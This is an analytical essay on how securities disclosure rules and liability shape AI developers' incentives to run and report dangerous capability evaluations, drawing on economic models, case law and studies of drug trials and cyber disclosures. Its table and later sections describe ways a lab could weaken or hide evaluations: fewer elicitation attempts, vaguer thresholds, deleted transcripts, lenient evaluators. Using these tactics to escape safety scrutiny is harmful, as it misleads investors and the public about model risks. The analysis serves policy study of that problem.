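Suppose a company is worth 100 with a safe model and 40 with a dangerous one, because investors expect the dangerous model to bring lawsuits, lost customers and delays. If one model in five is dangerous, an untested company is worth 88 on average. Companies publish the result if they find their model safe, and stay silent if they find it dangerous or never test it.

If investors think that a share *t* of companies test, they will pay a silent company

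*S* = (88(1 − *t*) + 40 × 0.2*t*) / ((1 − *t*) + 0.2*t*)

The numerator is the total value of the untested companies and the tested companies with bad results, and the denominator is the number of these companies. If half of the companies test, the price is 48 / 0.6 = 80.

A company with a bad result therefore gains 40 by hiding it. A company deciding whether to test can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96 if it tests and 80 if it doesn't, so the test is worth 16 before subtracting its cost.

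| Share of companies that investors think test | Price of a silent company | Gain from hiding a bad result | Gain from testing, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 48 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 16 |
| 90% | 57 | 17 | 34 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 48 |

In this example, testing becomes more attractive as investors expect it more. If a test costs 12, no company will pay for it when investors expect nobody to test, but every company will when they expect half of companies to test. An industry could therefore stay at no testing or at universal testing.

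If the law requires companies to disclose every result they have, silence shows only that a company hasn't tested, so investors pay 88. A company that tests can also expect 88 on average (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40). Testing doesn't raise the expected share price, so a company that looks only at its share price will stop testing.

Of the lost 16, 8 is the average value of being able to hide a bad result, which the company can no longer do. The other 8 is the rise in an untested company's price, because investors no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result. A disclosure rule meant to protect investors therefore also benefits companies that don't test.

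Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found an extreme form of this effect in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In their model, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free, so without a disclosure rule buyers assume that every seller has tested, and the unraveling argument applies again. With a disclosure rule, buyers can take a seller's silence to mean that it didn't test.

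American securities law falls between the two rules in the example. A developer can often stay silent about test results in a quarterly report but has much less freedom to do so in a registration statement. By this logic, the incentive not to test is strongest in the months before a share sale.

The example also assumes that dangerous capabilities lower a company's value. That is reasonable for help with biological weapons but less so for hacking skills, which can make a model easier to sell.

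### Is more testing better?

A company in the example would pay up to 16 for a test that creates no value. The test moves money between companies and investors, but the average company is worth 88 with or without the test. For this reason, Shavell (1994) concluded in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that sellers who may stay silent have too strong an incentive to investigate, and that sellers should have to disclose what they find.

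Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached the less definite answer that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. In their model, companies face different testing costs, and consumers use the results to decide what to buy. Companies test more when they may withhold results, and some of the extra tests bring good news that consumers would otherwise never have heard. Mandatory disclosure lets consumers see every result, but from fewer tests. When demand is linear, a company under mandatory disclosure captures exactly half of the information's value to society, so it tests too little.

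Dangerous capability evaluations matter mainly because someone can act on the results. Suppose safeguards costing 15 would raise the value of a company with a dangerous model from 40 to 90, or to 75 after subtracting their cost. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is now worth 0.2 × (75 − 40) = 7, so a company will run any test that costs less than 7.

If the company may stay silent and half of companies test, it would get a price of 80 if it hid the danger and only 75 if it fixed it. Being allowed to stay silent would therefore make the company more likely to test but less likely to fix what it finds. A company that expected the danger to come out later would be more likely to fix it, but an executive about to sell shares might sell before then. These prices reflect harm to people outside the company only if the company will have to pay for it, which widens the gap between the company's interest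 and the public's.

### Companies that already suspect a problem

Developers usually have some idea what a test will show, because they know how the previous model scored and how much stronger the new one is. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, studied this situation using the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations and must decide whether to hire a surveyor. If the law requires her to show buyers the report, she may prefer not to commission one.

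In the AI example, suppose half of developers are confident, with a 5 percent chance that their model is dangerous, and half are worried, with a 35 percent chance. The average is still 20 percent. Under mandatory disclosure, a confident developer can expect a price of 97 if it tests and 88 if it doesn't. A worried developer can expect only 79 if it tests, so it would rather not test, and the models most likely to be dangerous go untested.

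This can't last if testing is cheap, because once all the confident developers have tested, investors will work out that the others are worried and pay them only 79. Polinsky and Shavell made the same point in a footnote, noting that when companies have different private beliefs, the decision not to test is itself bad news. But if some confident developers skip the test because it is expensive or slow, investors can't tell them apart from the worried ones.

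Bar-Gill and Porat also considered a rule that lets sellers withhold a result until the contract is signed and then makes them reveal it. This rule preserves more of the incentive to investigate than disclosure before the sale, and the buyer can still repair the damage. It would work badly for listed shares because they trade every day, so a delay that protected sellers would hurt the people who bought from them during that delay.

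They also point out that a buyer can undermine any right to silence by asking. If the seller must answer truthfully, the right disappears, and a seller who refuses to answer looks guilty. Analysts can ask a chief executive on an earnings call whether a model has passed its biology tests. Securities law allows the company to say "no comment" but not to lie, so a refusal reveals little only if the company refuses every time, including when the news is good.

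### Damages for hiding a result

Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, extended his earlier model to make companies pay damages when investors discover that they withheld information. He found that these damages often fail to increase disclosure and can even reduce it.

The seller compares what it gains by hiding a result with the penalty it expects to pay. If there is a 25 percent chance of being caught, and damages are twice the buyers' overpayment, the expected penalty is half of what the seller gained, so it will still hide the result. Hiding remains profitable until the chance of being caught times the damages multiple reaches one.

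Buyers expect to receive some of those damages, so they pay more for a silent company. In the example where half of companies test, the price of a silent company rises from 80 to about 83.6. A company with a middling result worth 82 would have published it when that price was 80, but now does better by staying silent, even after allowing for the damages. The published version, Dye (2017), reports the same effect when the seller becomes more likely to be caught.

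The penalty also makes testing less attractive, because a bad result now has an expected cost even if the company hides it. In the example, the gain from testing falls from 16 to about 8.7. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) describes this as a trade-off for the regulator, since stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but discourages the search for information.

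In Dye's model, the seller keeps what buyers overpay, so the model fits a share offering better than ordinary trading, where the overpayment goes to other shareholders. Dye also assumes partial damages, which is realistic for securities suits.

### What makes testing pay

If investors could see whether a company had tested, it couldn't hide a bad result by staying silent. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the companies have information. But this doesn't necessarily lead to more testing. When companies have no private suspicions, investors will still pay 88 for a company they know hasn't tested. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) shows that investors can even be better off when they can't see whether a company tests, because a company can commit to learning nothing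 if its testing is visible but would be tempted to test if it could do so secretly.

Visible testing works better when companies have suspicions, because openly refusing to test then suggests that they are worried. This case is probably more realistic for a frontier developer. If Anthropic or OpenAI released a model without the usual biology results in its system card, investors would notice immediately.

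Compulsory testing removes the choice of whether to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure should be mandatory if regulators can control how much companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators can. American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to test how long the cables lasted. Mattress makers had to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but not to check whether the smoke was poisonous. A law could similarly require a hacking test with 20 attempts at each task, but it would be harder to require testers to think of a better prompt.

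The law can also penalize a failure to look for problems. In the mandatory-disclosure example, a test that costs 3 becomes worthwhile once the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds 3. Delaware corporate law has a penalty of this kind, though a weak one. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who make a good-faith effort to set one up are generally safe from liability, even if it works poorly. For a company like Anthropic, whose main product is its models, a board that never asked about dangerous capabilities would be taking a real legal risk, but receiving regular reports from a mediocre testing program would probably be enough to avoid it.

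### Rules that punish knowledge

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) is the best account of how ordinary liability can reward ignorance, an effect Wagner called "immunity for ignorance". Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. People who believed a product had given them cancer had to produce scientific evidence that it could cause cancer. The manufacturer was best placed to do that research, and if it did none, usually nobody else did either.

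She paired it with a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that tested and found a hazard had created evidence for its opponents. Some courts excused companies whose research met the state of the art, but others didn't, and plaintiffs could often choose where to sue. If a testing program fell slightly short of the standard, the company lost the defense and plaintiffs could still use the bad results. Regulators also demanded more tests from companies that reported a hazard, while those with nothing to report were likely to escape attention. Wagner (2004) extended the criticism to laws that don't require companies to assess harm but regulate them further when they do.

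Rule 10b-5 works in a similar way. An investor must prove intent or recklessness, and a company that has never tested a model for a capability is rarely in a position to lie about the result. Once it has tested, anyone who obtains the score can use it to challenge the company's statements about safety.

Section 11 has a different effect, because the issuer is liable for a false statement whether or not it knew. Suppose a developer wants to write in a prospectus that its model cannot help a novice build a weapon. There is a 20 percent chance that this is false and, if it is, a 10 percent chance that investors will find out in time to sue for $7.8 billion, the reduced maximum in the earlier damages example. The expected cost of the sentence is

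0.2 × 0.1 × $7.8 billion = $156 million

A reliable $5 million test would be cheap, since the developer could change the statement in its filing if the result was bad. Under Rule 10b-5, an honest developer that hadn't tested would already have little liability, so the same test would save it almost nothing.

Avoiding a test may not protect a company from liability. A company that assures investors about something it has never checked may be reckless, and courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed there was a high probability of a fact and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A chief executive who cancelled a biology test after seeing alarming early scores would fit that description, but one who never scheduled the test probably wouldn't.

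Section 11 makes the developer strictly liable only for what the registration statement says or must say. The developer can avoid the $156 million by deleting the sentence, which costs less than a test. The duty to discuss trends covers only those known to management, and a sincere opinion is hard to challenge unless its basis was inadequate. Section 11 therefore encourages testing mainly when a developer strongly wants to give investors a firm assurance. It puts steadier pressure on directors and underwriters, who must show that they investigated.

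Strict liability also does little if nobody can prove the error. In a 1992 article, Shavell argued that strict liability for accidents leads companies to learn the right amount about risk. Wagner objected that this assumes victims can get the evidence from someone other than the company. They usually can't when a chemical's formula is secret and the disease takes decades to appear. Investors in an AI company are better off, because outsiders can test a released model within hours. But if the company uses the model only internally, investors are in nearly the same position as Wagner's plaintiffs.

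Liability for the harm itself would also change a company's incentive to test. Polinsky and Shavell found that if companies must compensate every injured customer regardless of fault, customers no longer need to know the risk, and companies want to know it so they can set the right price. Securities law can't create this incentive because it compensates investors for misleading statements, while people harmed by a model must rely on other laws.

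*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes adjusting liability so that companies have to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. An equivalent for securities filings might require a developer to list the threat models it has identified but not tested. That would be awkward to write, but developers would no longer benefit from skipping tests and appearing to have nothing to report.

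### Six ways to adjust

A laboratory can reduce its legal exposure without giving up testing. The next table lists its options, which are predictions based on incentives rather than accounts of what any developer has done.

| Choice | What could reduce the legal risk | What pushes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test | Skip a test, or schedule it for after a share sale | Published safety policies, state laws and customers who expect results |
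| How hard to elicit | Allow fewer attempts and do no extra training | Outsiders who get a higher score after release |
| Which thresholds to set | Raise them or define them vaguely | Public comparison with the previous version |
| How to write results down | Report by telephone and delete transcripts early | Disclosure controls and laws against destroying evidence |
| Whether lawyers direct the work | Have counsel commission the tests | Courts that ask why the company really ran them |
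| Who tests | Hire a lenient evaluator | Government testers and researchers the company didn't choose |

Elicitation is probably the easiest part of testing to adjust without anyone noticing. Suppose a serious test catches every dangerous model, while a weak one catches a quarter of them. In the numerical example, 80 percent of models pass the serious test and 95 percent pass the weak one. If investors believe every test is serious, they pay 100 for a pass. A company that runs the weak test can then expect 97 (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40), compared with 88 for a serious test or no test. A rule that forces companies to disclose results but not elicitation effort therefore makes weak tests profitable.

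Investors who suspect this will pay only about 90.5 for any pass, the value of a pass on the weak test. Companies that test seriously then lose almost 10 points, so they have a reason to publish how many attempts and how much training they used. Escudé (2023), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, found something similar in a more general model, where a sender with limited ability to misreport influences its audience by choosing what not to learn rather than by deceiving it about what it has learned.

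Elicitation also has a commercial use, which gives developers a reason to test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) observed that safety evaluations often involve making a model better at the tested task, and that the lessons may help improve models generally. A developer that holds back on hacking tests may also be slower to learn how good its coding product is.

Thresholds affect what a company has to say about a score. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) predicts that sellers who choose their own tests will tend to prefer pass-or-fail ones, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. A capability threshold is a pass-or-fail test that a model fails by reaching the threshold. Raising the standard would therefore mean lowering the threshold, so that more models would fail and investors would learn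 more from a pass.

### The written record

Companies have long received advice to be careful about what employees put in writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes guidance warning companies that ordinary documents can sway a judge or jury "in the hands of an opposing attorney". Its example is an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw. The paper argues that without a duty to document dangers, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of them.

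*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) concerned the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness before the car went on sale, and the jury heard about them. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Few people would want to buy a car from a company that never crash-tested its prototypes, but Ford would have had a better defense against punitive damages if it had never run the tests.

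AI developers can't easily avoid creating written records, because every test run leaves a transcript and an automated grader may add a score. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats internal risk scores as records that opponents can demand in a lawsuit, and compares a system's logs to the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted in product cases. A company can set a short retention period for transcripts, but destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Deleting transcripts would also have prevented Anthropic from finding its fourth test incident.

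A company can more easily avoid writing a memo that explains the transcripts. That omission may do the most damage to safety, since a chief executive is unlikely to read thousands of transcripts. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors for reporting risks, because developers may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress information that others need.

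### Can a company keep a test report privileged?

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. If either covered a capability test report, the company could learn the result and still keep the report from shareholders who sued.

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended attorney-client privilege to lawyers' interviews with ordinary employees but held that it covers communications, not the underlying facts. Investors could therefore ask an engineer under oath whether a safeguard had failed, even though they could not obtain the engineer's message to counsel about it.

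Many documents have both a legal and a business purpose. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Grand Jury* (2021) that the primary purpose determines whether attorney-client privilege applies. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. is more generous to companies and asks whether legal advice was one of the significant purposes of an internal investigation. If a developer's published policy requires a test before every release, the results would be hard to keep privileged under either standard, because the company would have run the test anyway.

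Cases about data breaches are the closest parallel. After customer data was stolen from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing. The bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that the report had business uses. Target had run two investigations of its own breach, one for the ordinary response and one to help its lawyers, and in 2015 a court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the work from the second.

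A developer could follow Target's approach by running its normal evaluations openly and having counsel commission a separate analysis of what the results mean for a filing. This would be a legitimate use of lawyers, and investors could still obtain the scores. It would be more troubling if counsel commissioned the hardest tests and left the easy ones to the ordinary program.

Secrecy also has disadvantages for the company. Anthropic circulates its Risk Reports widely among staff, which helps them check the company's reasoning but would weaken any claim of privilege. Directors usually can't rely on a report to prove that they investigated a statement while refusing to produce it. Giving a privileged report to the SEC generally waives the privilege against private plaintiffs too.

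Lawyers may also displace the people who would fix the problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies then bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites signs of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. A red-team member is much less useful if they must send every finding to counsel and may not discuss it with the engineers who built the safeguard.

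### Choosing the tester

An outside evaluator can make a result more believable, but the developer usually decides whom to hire and on what terms. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* noted that evaluators may have an incentive to make their tests too easy if companies prefer to work with lenient ones. Confidentiality terms matter as much. Bar-Gill and Porat mention research on credit ratings that found that agencies' contracts let a company hide both an unwelcome rating and the fact that it had asked for one. An AI developer with similar terms could hire three evaluators and name only the one that reported the lowest score.

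Testers whom the company can't choose or silence can lead it to disclose more or less of what it finds. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that when concealment is costly, adding another source of information leads the existing sources to disclose more. A developer that knows the UK AI Security Institute may publish a bad result has less to gain by hiding its own. The paper also finds that an extra source can have perverse effects when disclosure is costly. Securities law creates both kinds of cost, since a company can be sued for hiding a score and for publishing one that turns out to be wrong. If its lawyers fear the second suit more, the company may leave the announcement to the institute.

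## Evidence on whether liability reduces or improves disclosure and testing

No published study appears to have measured how securities liability affects dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic listed its shares less than three weeks ago, and outsiders can't count the tests a company decides not to run. The nearest evidence comes from other fields. Accounting researchers have studied what companies told investors after the rules on shareholder suits changed, medical researchers have studied clinical trials whose results the law requires sponsors to publish, and lawyers have reviewed what companies file after a cyberattack.

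These studies measure three different outcomes: how much a company discloses, how much investors can learn from it, and how much testing the company does. A developer could double the length of its risk factors without telling investors anything new or running more tests. Most of the research covers the amount of disclosure, and very little covers testing.

### When the risk of a lawsuit changes

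According to Robinson, Skinner and Wang, managers disclose more when they fear being sued for staying silent and less when they fear being sued over a statement that turns out to be wrong. *Macquarie* removed much of the first fear for annual and quarterly reports but left the second in place, so by this reasoning it should lead companies to disclose less.

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies before and after the 1995 statute that created the safe harbor for forecasts. After the statute, more of these companies published earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. But the basic comparison is between earlier and later years, so the increase may also reflect the late-1990s boom, when technology companies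 had plenty of good news to forecast.

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, studied the defendants in 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies disclosed less after being sued, and the study found no sign that the lawsuits led to better disclosure. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, questioned what this proves, partly because a company facing a suit has often just had a bad year, and managers who can't predict the next quarter have less to forecast anyway.

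Disclosure also affects the chance of a lawsuit, as the American Accounting Association points out, so researchers prefer to study changes in the law that affect some companies and not others. For example, many states made derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, harder to bring. They adopted "universal demand" laws, which require the shareholder to ask the board to act first. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies under these laws then issued more earnings forecasts and voluntary 8-Ks, and wrote longer discussions of their results.

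Studies of shareholder class actions found the opposite. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit made it harder for investors to plead fraud. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Houston, Lin and colleagues, used that ruling and two other legal events to compare affected companies with similar ones elsewhere. Companies that expected fewer lawsuits issued fewer earnings forecasts, and the drop was mainly in forecasts of bad news. Three years after the ruling, companies in the circuit averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, against 3.5 elsewhere, according to CFO Dive. *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, by Dong and Zhang (2019), found that the quantity and quality of disclosure in the circuit fell when the risk of a suit fell, and rose when a later event raised that risk.

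| Study | What changed | What companies did | Implied effect of liability on the amount disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Suits over forecasts became harder | Issued more forecasts | Reduces it |
| Rogers and Van Buskirk | Investors sued the company | Disclosed less | Reduces it |
| Bourveau and colleagues | Derivative suits became harder | Issued more forecasts and 8-Ks | Reduces it |
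| Houston and colleagues | Class actions became harder | Issued fewer forecasts, mainly of bad news | Increases it |

*Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment* (2023) re-examined the last two experiments and found that more disclosure did not mean better-informed investors. Companies made more frequent disclosures after derivative suits became harder, but the gap between well-informed and poorly informed traders widened significantly. When class actions became harder, companies disclosed less often and the gap hardly changed. The paper's explanation is that class actions under Rule 10b-5 are about disclosure, while derivative suits can address many other kinds of misconduct, so weakening derivative suits also changes how managers run the company.

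The class-action result is the most relevant to a worrying capability score because it concerns bad news and the kind of suit an AI developer would probably face. It suggests that the threat of a suit makes companies warn investors early. But a bad quarter becomes public within weeks anyway, when the company publishes its accounts. An early warning only brings forward the fall in the share price and reduces the number of people who buy at the inflated price. A bad capability score may never become public, so a developer that warns investors could cause a loss that silence would have avoided.

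*The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) found that defendants that had disclosed more through press releases and conference calls were more likely to do badly in securities class actions, although earlier research had found that volunteering bad news can lower the risk and cost of a suit. The 2015 finding matters for AI developers because they publish so much about their models outside their filings.

Companies can also reduce their litigation risk by timing their disclosures. Furchtgott and Partnoy, in *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, studied more than 1,600 companies that corrected their accounts between 2003 and 2009. They found evidence that some managers released bad news alongside other announcements, partly in response to *Dura*, which requires investors to link their loss to the truth coming out. A developer that publishes a system card on launch day does something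 similar, because investors learn of a worrying score at the same time as the good news of a new product. Developers were doing this well before any of them planned a listing, so the practice probably has little to do with *Dura*.

### Longer warnings and more informative ones

The SEC's 2005 rule on risk factors lets researchers compare voluntary warnings with mandatory ones. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found that companies at greater risk of a suit listed more risk factors, revised them more from year to year and wrote them more readably. These differences were large while the warnings were voluntary and shrank once the SEC required them. In an earlier version, they reported that warnings from the companies at greater risk of a suit revealed significantly more about their actual risk only in the voluntary period.

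*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) found that companies added warnings to their forecasts when the risk of a lawsuit rose but did not remove them when it fell. An investor who sees a long list of AI risks therefore can't tell which ones the company is worried about now.

It is less clear whether liability makes filings easier to read. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues found in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* that companies wrote more readable filings after the Ninth Circuit ruling reduced their litigation risk, which seems to contradict Nelson and Pritchard. But Nelson and Pritchard compared companies that faced different levels of risk and may have differed in other ways too, while Ganguly and colleagues looked at what happened when the risk changed.

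Requiring companies to disclose risk factors may have encouraged them to make forecasts. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared companies that already published risk factors before 2005 with those that started only when the SEC required it (HKUST, 2022). The late starters then made more forward-looking statements because their managers saw less legal risk in doing so. The new risk factors could probably also serve as the cautionary statements the safe harbor requires, which would explain the lower risk. For an AI developer, the same effect would produce more predictions about future models but no additional test scores.

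*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research on how cybersecurity warnings became less informative. Companies that disclosed cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the disclosures were useful to investors. After SEC guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it, and disclosure became a weaker predictor of breaches.

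AI warnings have spread even faster. Allmendinger and colleagues report that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies listed AI among their material risks in 2025, up from 12 percent two years earlier. To see what these warnings covered, they matched 1,901 AI incidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars and harmful chatbot answers, with the filings of the companies that supplied or used the systems. They counted an incident as covered if the company's risk factors mentioned the general type of harm, which is a generous standard.

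By that standard, coverage improved. In 2022, 68 percent of incidents involved a type of harm that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. By the first half of 2026, the figure was 26 percent. But the warnings rarely became more specific after an incident. In 845 cases, the company disclosed the type of harm both before and after the incident. In 378 of these, it left the passage unchanged, and in another 368 it changed the wording without adding anything about the risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

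These figures can't show whether liability caused the spread of AI warnings or kept them vague, because every company in the sample was subject to American securities law. They also don't measure testing, and the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private during the period. The figures do show that AI companies can disclose many more risks while saying almost nothing about particular events. Companies may benefit from this, since Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk.

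### When companies must publish their results

Drug trials are useful for studying the effects of compulsory publication because researchers can compare published results with those in regulators' files. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) makes this comparison for 74 trials. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective, and only 3 were published in a way that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51 percent positive.

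A 2007 federal law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them in a public database and post the results, usually within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 percent of the trials, and for 64 percent when late results are included. The FDA could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone. If nobody enforced a duty to publish AI test results, developers would probably also publish many of them late or not at all.

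Selective publication has become less common, however. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and colleagues covered 30 trials of newer antidepressants and found that about half of the unfavourable trials had appeared openly in journals, compared with roughly a tenth of the unfavourable trials of older antidepressants.

Registration may also change what trials find. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, but only 2 of the 25 published later did. Researchers who register a trial have to name its main outcome in advance, so they can't pick the most flattering one after seeing the data. Registration may not explain the whole change, because ordinary medical care also improved over those years, making it harder for new treatments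 to do better.

Registering test plans in advance would help with some AI tests. A developer could record the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold before it started, and investors would know if it later dropped tasks with unfavorable results. A public register would also reveal tests that the developer abandoned when the scores started to climb. But elicitation is partly a search for methods that nobody thought of at the start, so a tester who had to follow a fixed protocol might miss a better prompt and report a score that was too low. The developer could avoid this by registering the basic test and reporting any further elicitation separately.

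The drug evidence is least helpful on how much companies test. A drug company needs trials to win approval, so it can't escape a duty to publish bad results by running none. An AI developer usually doesn't need approval to release a model. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that SB 53 doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe a test or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails the developer's own test. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have barred the release of models that failed defined tests. Without such a rule, AI developers could respond to a duty to publish everything by testing less, as the economic models predict companies may, even though drug companies have kept running trials.

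*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* examined corporate research in general, using 23 states that adopted universal demand laws between 1989 and 2005. These laws made derivative suits harder to bring, and companies then spent more on research and development and produced more valuable patents. If capability testing behaved like other research, a lower risk of lawsuits would lead to more of it. But unlike most research, a test for biological weapons capabilities isn't aimed at a product the company can sell.

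A study of mines comes closest to isolating the effect of a securities filing on safety. After the 2010 Upper Big Branch mine explosion, Congress required listed mine owners to report safety violations in their SEC filings, although the mine regulator already published them online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Citations for violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while labor productivity fell by about 0.9 percent.

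This suggests that repeating public information in a filing can change what managers do, perhaps because investors and directors pay more attention to it there. It weakens the argument that a developer needn't discuss its tests in a filing because they are already in a system card. The comparison is imperfect because federal inspectors write the citations, so a mine owner who wants fewer of them has to run a safer mine, or at least satisfy an inspector. An AI developer that wants a lower capability score can test less thoroughly.

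### Reporting cyberattacks within four days

The SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents took effect for most companies in December 2023. It requires a company to describe a material incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Many early filers used the new Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews filings, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and to report others under Item 8.01.

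The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 of these reports, from 48 companies, in roughly the rule's first year and found that fewer than 10 percent described the incident's material impact. Companies had reported quickly, and the four-day deadline may partly explain why so few described the impact, since a company rarely knows within a week what an attack will cost. A rule that gave developers four days to report a capability finding would have the same problem if the testers needed two weeks to reproduce it.

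Outsiders who know about a breach can also expose a company that hides it. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. But a capability finding on an unreleased model may be known only to the developer's staff and perhaps an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. A reporting rule for such findings modelled on Item 1.05 would therefore be easier to evade than Item 1.05 itself.

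*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI disclosures that are more detailed, timely and comparable, and that are based on effects on a company's operations, customers or finances rather than on an "abstract AI capability". Under that approach, a developer might not have to report a dangerous test result until it delayed a product or led a customer to leave. The advantage is that courts and investors already know how to judge such effects, but they have no settled way to judge a score on a hacking test.

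### What AI developers have changed

Several developers changed how they test or report their tests in the months around an offering. No source links any of the changes in the next table to securities liability. The last column describes how each one could affect a company's legal risk, whatever the reason for the change.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Possible effect on legal risk |
|---|---|---|
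| Anthropic loosened safety commitments it had made regardless of what rivals did (February 2026) | If one developer paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace | Fewer firm promises for investors to cite |
| Anthropic's oversight trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports (April 2026) | None stated for this change | More evidence for directors, but also more public criticism |
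| xAI revised its safety framework (June 2026) | None published | Fewer statements about the changes that could be wrong |
| Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated AI research (July 2026) | The start of rapid self-improvement had proved hard to define | A crossing to disclose might come later |
| Anthropic stopped giving fully unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff and guaranteed them to at least 200 employees (July 2026) | Some information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Fewer potential witnesses |
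| OpenAI divided catastrophic-risk work among subject specialists (reported August 2026) | "Streamlining", according to press reports | Results might take longer to reach the people who write filings |

Anthropic explained the July change to its threshold in some detail. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. The change reduced the number of situations the company might have to announce, which is what a cautious securities lawyer would want. But four months later, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might soon meet even the narrower definition.

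The outside reviews could improve the information investors get. Anthropic must obtain one when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic can withhold material from them if sharing it would endanger its "legal right to treat it as confidential". This exception is about confidentiality rather than shareholder claims, but it shows that legal considerations already affect what reviewers see.

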